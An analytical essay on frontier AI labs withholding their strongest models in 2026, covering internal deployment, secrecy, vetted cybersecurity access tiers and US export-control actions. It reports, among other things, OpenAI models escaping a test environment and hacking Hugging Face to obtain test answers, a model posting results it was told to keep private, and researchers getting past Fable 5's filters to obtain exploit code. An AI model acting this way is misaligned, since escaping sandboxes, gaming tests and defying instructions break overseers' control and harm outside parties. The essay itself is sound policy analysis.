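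According to Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos from late February. The public got a model of that class on June 9, about three and a half months later. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that the usual delay between a new capability and its announcement is three to nine months, which puts this gap near the lower end.

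According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a newer internal model, Model 2, that was better than Mythos 5, which the company had given to vetted partners in June. Models 3 and 4 had finished training by October. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September, the best internal model led the best public one by an average of about five points on Anthropic's index.

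Without these internal models, the acceleration that METR measured is hard to see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public releases can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

OpenAI gained from a similar head start. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release and had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Days after that release, OpenAI announced that a still more capable model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Liberty asks whether a company with such a lead extends it faster than rivals can close it. If each unreleased model helps the company build the next one before rivals catch up, releasing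 a model doesn't close the gap.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. He argues that releasing a model will become more burdensome for the leading company and benefit it less. The company has to build filters and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for jobs such as slide design that its own researchers don't need. Each release may also provoke workers who fear for their jobs, and then the government. A company that expects to reach superhuman AI first also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

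Faster progress widens the gap even if the delay stays the same. If Anthropic is advancing twice as fast as before, a three-month delay now holds back as much progress as a six-month delay once did.

### One leading project or several

How much a developer loses by refusing to sell depends on who else is selling. This matters in a debate over whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work.

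Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good. A merger might reduce reckless racing between Western companies, and one large project might protect its weights better, though it would also attract more serious attacks. The main worry is that a merger would concentrate power. Part of this worry is that a single project would not have to compete for customers by offering better products sooner and more cheaply.

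A single project with no competitors would have a strong reason to sell something, because it could charge monopoly prices, but it wouldn't have to sell its best model. It could sell a weaker one at a high markup, since buyers would have no alternative, and use the best one to extend its lead.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about when developers will withhold their best models. It argues that one or two companies with a long lead should sell their best models at a high markup, while a company with only a narrow lead may do better to keep its best model and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older models.

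Selling access to the strongest system makes sense if the developer cares only about profit. It makes less sense if the developer wants power or expects its lead to grow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI could improve itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. No customer could pay enough to match that. A developer that believed this could happen and wanted the power would keep its best model, whatever the length of its lead.

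Competition among several companies doesn't guarantee that any of them will sell access to its strongest system. Suppose it costs $50 million to set up a service for customers, a lone seller would earn $300 million before that expense, and two sellers would push the price down to the cost of running the model. A second seller couldn't recover its $50 million, so nobody would want to be second. In theory, every company might hold back to avoid a price war. But any of them could earn $250 million by selling first, so they are unlikely to keep holding back, especially once investors want revenue.

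Events in 2026 suggest that competition forces developers to sell, but with a delay. Big Technology counts perhaps five to seven companies at or near the front, and Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their best models to themselves for months before selling them. Other factors also affected the timing. Anthropic said in April that its safeguards weren't ready, and R&D World suspects that a shortage of chips contributed.

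A government could try to get the benefits of competition from a single project by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access. Forethought considers this less reliable than real competition. A rule that makes a project share its models can be repealed, whereas a company with rivals has to sell to survive.

### Competing with one's own customers

AI developers have begun selling products that compete with their customers'. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Design. OpenAI has built Codex into its ChatGPT app. Both companies compete with firms such as Cursor, which offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside its own programming tool. Cursor also competes with them by training its own models on records of which edits programmers accept. Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs itself.

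None of this is hoarding as long as customers can buy the same models that the developer's products use. Astra, as Sottiaux describes it, comes closer to hoarding, because OpenAI's product team worked with a model that competing software companies couldn't yet buy. The advantage lasted only until the release, but six months of product plans is a substantial head start in software.

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of hoarding. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and called the concentration of power with AI terrifying. There is also a financial reason to believe him, at least for now, because withholding the best models would probably wreck a developer's API sales, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

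### The argument against secret development

A developer can keep a model without keeping it secret, as Anthropic did when it published test results for Mythos. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects to developers who hide what they have. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI could well arrive before 2030, and its developer could probably hide it for months.
2. The company's leaders will want to hide it, because they fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop.
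3. A few dozen people will then have to judge whether the system can be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to act on.
4. So few people, working in a hurry, will probably miss serious flaws, and a very capable system with the wrong goals may actively prevent them from finding out.
5. If the system does work as intended, the same few people will have unprecedented power, and even well-meaning people will be tempted to abuse it.

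Secrecy is unsafe because too few people look for flaws, and unethical because it leaves everyone else at the mercy of a small group.

Developers have so far been less secretive than the essay expects. Model 2 finished training in July, and Anthropic disclosed it in August. In September OpenAI wrote that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the labs. Both companies have publicised mathematical proofs by unreleased models.

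But the companies still choose what outsiders learn. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material from METR's own report, and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

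Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended these cuts for both security and business reasons. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

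The essay answers that rivals are already moving about as fast as they can, and that foreign governments will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its work from the US Congress but not from Soviet spies. As a compromise, the essay proposes that developers keep their weights secret but publish the scores of their best internal models and their reasons for thinking them safe. Developers would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers test these models under close monitoring.

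McCandlish's defence of secrecy is strongest for training methods, which a competitor could copy. It does much less to justify hiding test scores or safety arguments, because these reveal little about how to build the model. Publishing them could still attract thieves by showing how valuable the weights are.

One commenter on the essay doubts that publicity would spread power. The developer, or a government that took over the project, would still choose the system's goals, and no reliable method exists for giving all of humanity a say. This seems right about power, but it doesn't answer the argument that publicity would improve safety, since ten thousand researchers may find a flaw that a few dozen missed, whoever is in charge.

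### Whether keeping a model inside makes it safer

According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic consider future models too dangerous to release and want to keep them for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

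Patel argues that if a company can't trust its monitoring to catch a model helping someone make a weapon, it can't trust the same monitoring to catch a model corrupting its successor. He would therefore require developers to release a model publicly before using it to build the next one.

The argument is convincing for the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes, but less convincing for misuse, which becomes more likely as the number of users grows. Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that staff sometimes test versions with no safeguards, which a malicious employee or an intruder could use.

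Internal models have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its guardrails, and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to get the test answers. OpenAI had withdrawn another unreleased model, which had ignored instructions to keep its results private and posted them online.

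Governments are unlikely to spot such problems early. They can't reliably tell which systems developers run internally or what those systems can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and most legal duties begin only when a developer releases a model. Developers also have no standard way to report on internal models, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes. A developer that keeps its best model for itself therefore avoids much of the scrutiny that would come with selling it.

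## Access for vetted customers only

A developer that considers a model too risky to sell openly can still give outsiders access after checking who they are, what they plan to do with the model and how well they will guard it.

Under vetted access, approval depends on the customer rather than its country. A water company in Brazil that wants to look for security flaws in its own control software, and keeps its accounts secure, should pass on the same terms as one in Texas. A firm that breaks into phones for paying clients may fail even if it is based in the developer's own country. Under an allies-only rule, the Brazilian company's access would depend on Brazil's relations with the developer's country, whatever the company planned to do.

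In practice, judging customers by their country overlaps with judging them by their security. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the rules for its current scheme, lists among the possible reasons for refusal the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. A careful company may therefore be refused because its government could demand its login. The country counts here as evidence about security, though the effect on the company may be the same.

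### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that this general-purpose model had become so good at programming that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Exploiting a flaw means using it to break into or crash a system.

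Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The search cost about $20,000, according to VentureBeat, though the run that found the flaw cost under $50. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

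Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The project had 12 named members: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

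In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

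On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access. The additions included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic did not decide the pace of expansion alone, as the White House at one point refused to let it widen access.

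### One model, two products

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, to approved users. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch. Both products were less than half as expensive as Mythos Preview, at $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output.

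Approval covers one subject at a time, since a customer who needs unrestricted help in one field may not need it in another. Glasswing members who moved to Mythos 5 got the model without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biomedical researchers, which would remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones.

This arrangement is only as safe as the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the blocks on any request, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such tricks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. It therefore keeps records of all use of these models, including by business customers, for 30 days.

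Both products went offline for part of June after a US export-control letter. In October Anthropic replaced case-by-case admission with three tiers that security professionals can apply for. The tiers cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic sets these terms:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
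| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team access needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof of its work. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government, and it moved existing Glasswing members into that tier without making them reapply.

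### OpenAI's Daybreak

In April, OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model tuned for security work, to customers who passed identity checks, CyberScoop reported. Its wider programme, Daybreak, followed in May. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, and Red adds models trained specifically for security research.

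The tiers differ greatly because a model can be protected both by filters around it and by its own training to refuse. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with all its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%.

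In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a request for a tool that gets around the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Such a tool would be as useful to a thief as to a security tester, so preventing misuse at this tier depends almost entirely on the check on the customer.

OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations for Red access, while Anthropic limits its two upper tiers to organisations. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so two equally trustworthy applicants may get different answers.

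### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview and giving it to selected defenders can be put in five steps.

1. The model's skills would do serious damage in some people's hands.
2. Defenders who get the model first can fix flaws before attackers find them.
3. Attackers can't soon get the same skills elsewhere.
4. Vetting keeps the model away from people who would misuse it.
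5. The developer chooses its partners fairly.

The first four concern whether the policy makes people safer. The fifth matters even if it does, because a policy can reduce attacks and still give some companies an unearned advantage.

### How dangerous the model was

Anthropic's most striking evidence is a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs in web pages. Anthropic gave each model 50 known flaws and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that every attempt began with a crash someone had already found, that Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for the test, and that nobody outside the company had repeated the test.

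The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Anthropic's model and found that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks from start to finish.

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, as the programmer Simon Willison points out in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), but he considers the caution justified. He traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quotes maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a common tool for transferring data, who had noticed before the announcement that AI-written security reports had gone from mostly worthless to often very good. The premise seems sound, although the size of Mythos Preview's lead is less certain than the 181-to-2 score implies.

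### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A head start is useful only if defenders can find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it before attackers have a similar model. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but the other steps still depended mostly on people.

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries, but he also noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches, and he found something "fishy" in the data. In September, the researcher Patrick Garrity said that less than 1% of the discovered flaws had a fix.

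Anthropic publishes a running count of possible flaws that all its Claude models have found in open-source software. By November 2 the total was 37,966. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about one in eight. The count listed 97 fixes on May 22, so maintainers had since added about three a day. At that pace, they would need almost four more years to fix the remaining reported flaws. This is a crude projection, since some fixes go unrecorded and many of the flaws are minor. Even a fix in the source code protects nobody until users install it, and in the meantime attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

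Mythos Preview's severity ratings didn't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first. Help Net Security describes 27 published flaws that had both the model's rating and an independent one. The model rated eight of them critical, but the independent rating agreed on only one. In one case, the model missed that an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. It was much better at judging whether a flaw was real. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its findings by November and confirmed 94% of them, though the reviewed findings may not be typical of the rest.

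Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster than volunteers. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within weeks, and Palo Alto Networks issued more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. The head start therefore seems to have helped the large partners a lot and open-source projects less, even though large companies also depend on open-source code.

Some of this progress came without the restricted model. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Business customers used the product to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it launched.

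The argument is weaker in biology. A few months' delay can give developers time to fix a software flaw, but it isn't long enough to protect people from a new virus. Vetting in biology would have to last much longer, perhaps indefinitely, and supporters would have to defend it as a permanent rule rather than a head start.

### How soon others could catch up

Researchers soon questioned whether Mythos Preview's skills were as rare as Anthropic suggested. AISLE, a company that builds AI security systems, gave small, cheap open-weight models the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis, according to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort concludes that the expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model, a conclusion that also benefits AISLE commercially.

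The results varied widely from one flaw to the next. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* reports that one open model reconstructed the whole OpenBSD attack in a single run and essentially proposed the real fix. Another, which had done well on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. In a separate test by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

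A model finds a flaw far more easily when it is shown the right piece of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* stresses that AISLE's first study did not show that anyone could find flaws in a large program just by pointing a cheap model at it. AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches whole programs without a hint. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a very small model. AISLE already knew about this flaw, but the scanner also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

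Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and AISLE's researchers accept that writing a working exploit may need a model like Mythos. So these studies don't show that withholding Mythos was pointless, but they suggest that attackers could already find some of the same flaws, which makes the slow pace of fixing them more worrying.

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. In April, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. In June, OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI vetted the users of the cyber model and put filters on the ordinary one, so defenders could still have a head start over attackers until somebody offered the same skills without such limits. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned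 that they might release them without safeguards.

### Whether vetting keeps the wrong people out

A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly guessed where the model was located online (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, 2026).

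Nobody had vetted these users, so better checks on applicants would not have stopped them. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully but failed to keep others out. Each new partner adds staff, contractors and passwords that an intruder could exploit, even if every partner is honest.

For Red Team access, the October rules require an organisation to have phishing-resistant logins, devices under its own control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. But the organisation itself attests that it has these controls. Identity checks are similarly limited, since a passport doesn't show what an applicant will do once approved. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also monitor approved users.

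Vetting gets harder as a programme grows. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 means harm, and the developer catches nine in ten of them while wrongly refusing one honest applicant in 20. With 200 applicants, probably none will be malicious. With 200,000, the developer will admit about 20 malicious applicants and turn away almost 10,000 honest ones. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so the larger figure is the relevant one. Checking each of them as closely as it checked its first 50 partners would be enormously expensive.

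A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving most customers the model's results instead of direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. This seems the most promising way to reach small organisations, although a detailed description of a flaw can still help an attacker who scans code that other people use.

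### Who gets in, and who gains

Anthropic's first partners were mostly very large companies. It can defend this choice on safety grounds, because a fix to Windows or a major browser also protects people with no connection to Anthropic. If the aim is to protect as many people as possible before attackers catch up, the makers of the most widely used software should come first.

That reasoning supports letting Microsoft scan its own code, but it doesn't settle whether a security company should get a model its competitors can't use. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection to other businesses, and early access could improve their products as well as make their own code safer. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Companies with good contacts presumably had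 an advantage over a five-person firm or a regional hospital, and some European banks were left out.

Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most dangerous capabilities while limiting who can use them, as Axios notes. This is a reason to want someone other than the seller to check the safety argument, though it doesn't make the argument false. Outside checks were difficult at first. In June VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noted that Anthropic had claimed in April to have found thousands of serious flaws but had publicly identified only one that had an official catalogue number.

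Both companies have tried to widen access with subsidies. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, with state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure among the recipients. Credits cover the cost of running the model, but they don't pay volunteers to write fixes, which is where the backlog is.

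Published criteria are fairer than lobbying, because a small firm can read the requirements and apply without knowing anyone at Anthropic. But Anthropic still writes the criteria and decides who meets them. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and an applicant it refuses can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. In April the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be a better place for large security projects like Glasswing.

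## When a government chooses the customers: the United States in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the White House refused. Around 50 organisations already had the model through Project Glasswing, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, mentions security concerns and a worry about compute. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and feared that extra users would leave the government with less access to the model.

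The security concern calls for careful checks on new users, but the worry about compute is a reason to refuse even the most careful users. Other large customers share that worry, and they can pay for reserved capacity. The government's position was also awkward, because the White House was guarding its own access to Anthropic's models after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

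The refusal came before the president had signed any order on releasing such models, and it seems to have relied on influence alone. It didn't last long. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing partners, and Trump signed an order giving the government a regular role in choosing who gets such models early.

### Executive Order 14409

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can't create a new duty for companies unless a law already gives the president that power. An early draft of Trump's order would have made government review mandatory, and a later draft asked for 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump signed a voluntary version with a shorter review.

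The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For a developer that takes part, the process works like this:

1. Federal agencies run classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
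4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would not qualify.

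Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set the threshold and design the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, that major developers may decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models on federal computers would also give hackers an attractive target.

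One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. This limits only what officials can do under that part of the order and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. Another clause denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that the government leaves off the partner list can't sue under the order alone.

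*New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a 2026 article by lawyers in Mondaq, suggests that the framework would be close to mandatory in practice, since a developer that stayed out would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how much pressure it could apply under a different law.

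### The letter of June 12

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report.

The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A payment card or network address may suggest where a customer is, but not her nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

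The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's filters. By Anthropic's account, they did this essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 found several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

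If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that account is correct, the government reversed its approval after three days.

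### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

US export-control rules require a licence to transfer certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a transaction that didn't need one before. BIS doesn't publish a rule or notify anyone else when it sends one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers linked to China. The restrictions often become public rules later.

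The ban on foreign users inside the United States relied on the idea of a deemed export. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code (the form of a program that programmers write) to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country. If a firm in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the design stays in Texas.

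Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

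### Whether the law fits

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls several parts of the letter unprecedented. The most doubtful part is the assumption that a company exports something when a foreigner uses a hosted model, since the user never sees the weights or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it.

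The government could reply that a model's answers do give away the technology, because they make distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison with distillation isn't perfect, since Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation to extract its models' abilities. But Lutnick's ban covered every foreign user, including those who asked the model far too few questions to distill it.

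It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not identify any such item. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might qualify if they contain information needed to build something the rules already control. This would avoid the problem of remote access, because the user does receive the answer. But the letter applied to the models themselves, and most of their answers have nothing to do with controlled goods.

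The geographical reach is hard to justify too. Mayer Brown accepts that there is some basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence will use these models, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries seems a poor basis for blocking users elsewhere, such as an accountant in Canada.

Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which excludes published software from the regulations. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible because Fable 5 was so widely available. The argument has problems, though, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without publishing its weights or code. If answering a prompt doesn't release the model, answering millions of prompts probably doesn't publish it. The exclusion would help even less with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

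Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had overreached. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered its authority plausible but found the facts murky. The government would have had a stronger case for a narrower order because, as the Harvard essay accepts, a foreign employee who works directly with a model's weights probably does receive controlled technology.

On June 18, members of Congress questioned the ban's legal basis in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the ban. Commerce withdrew it within a week of the suit. The withdrawal removed most of what Legion wanted a court to undo, but Commerce did not have to concede that it lacked the power to impose the ban.

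### Restoring access in two steps

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. A Brazilian engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while an equally careful company in Brazil could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

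Fable 5 stayed off until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Organisations on the government's list |
| From July 1 | Customers worldwide | Approved US organisations |

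Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. It promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around its filters, and set aside significant compute for government testing and research. The last promise partly addresses the concern behind the refusal in April. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

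Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence after June 30, but the government still influenced which customers could use it. Anthropic restored access only to the US organisations that the government had approved on June 26, and it was still coordinating with officials over access for the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

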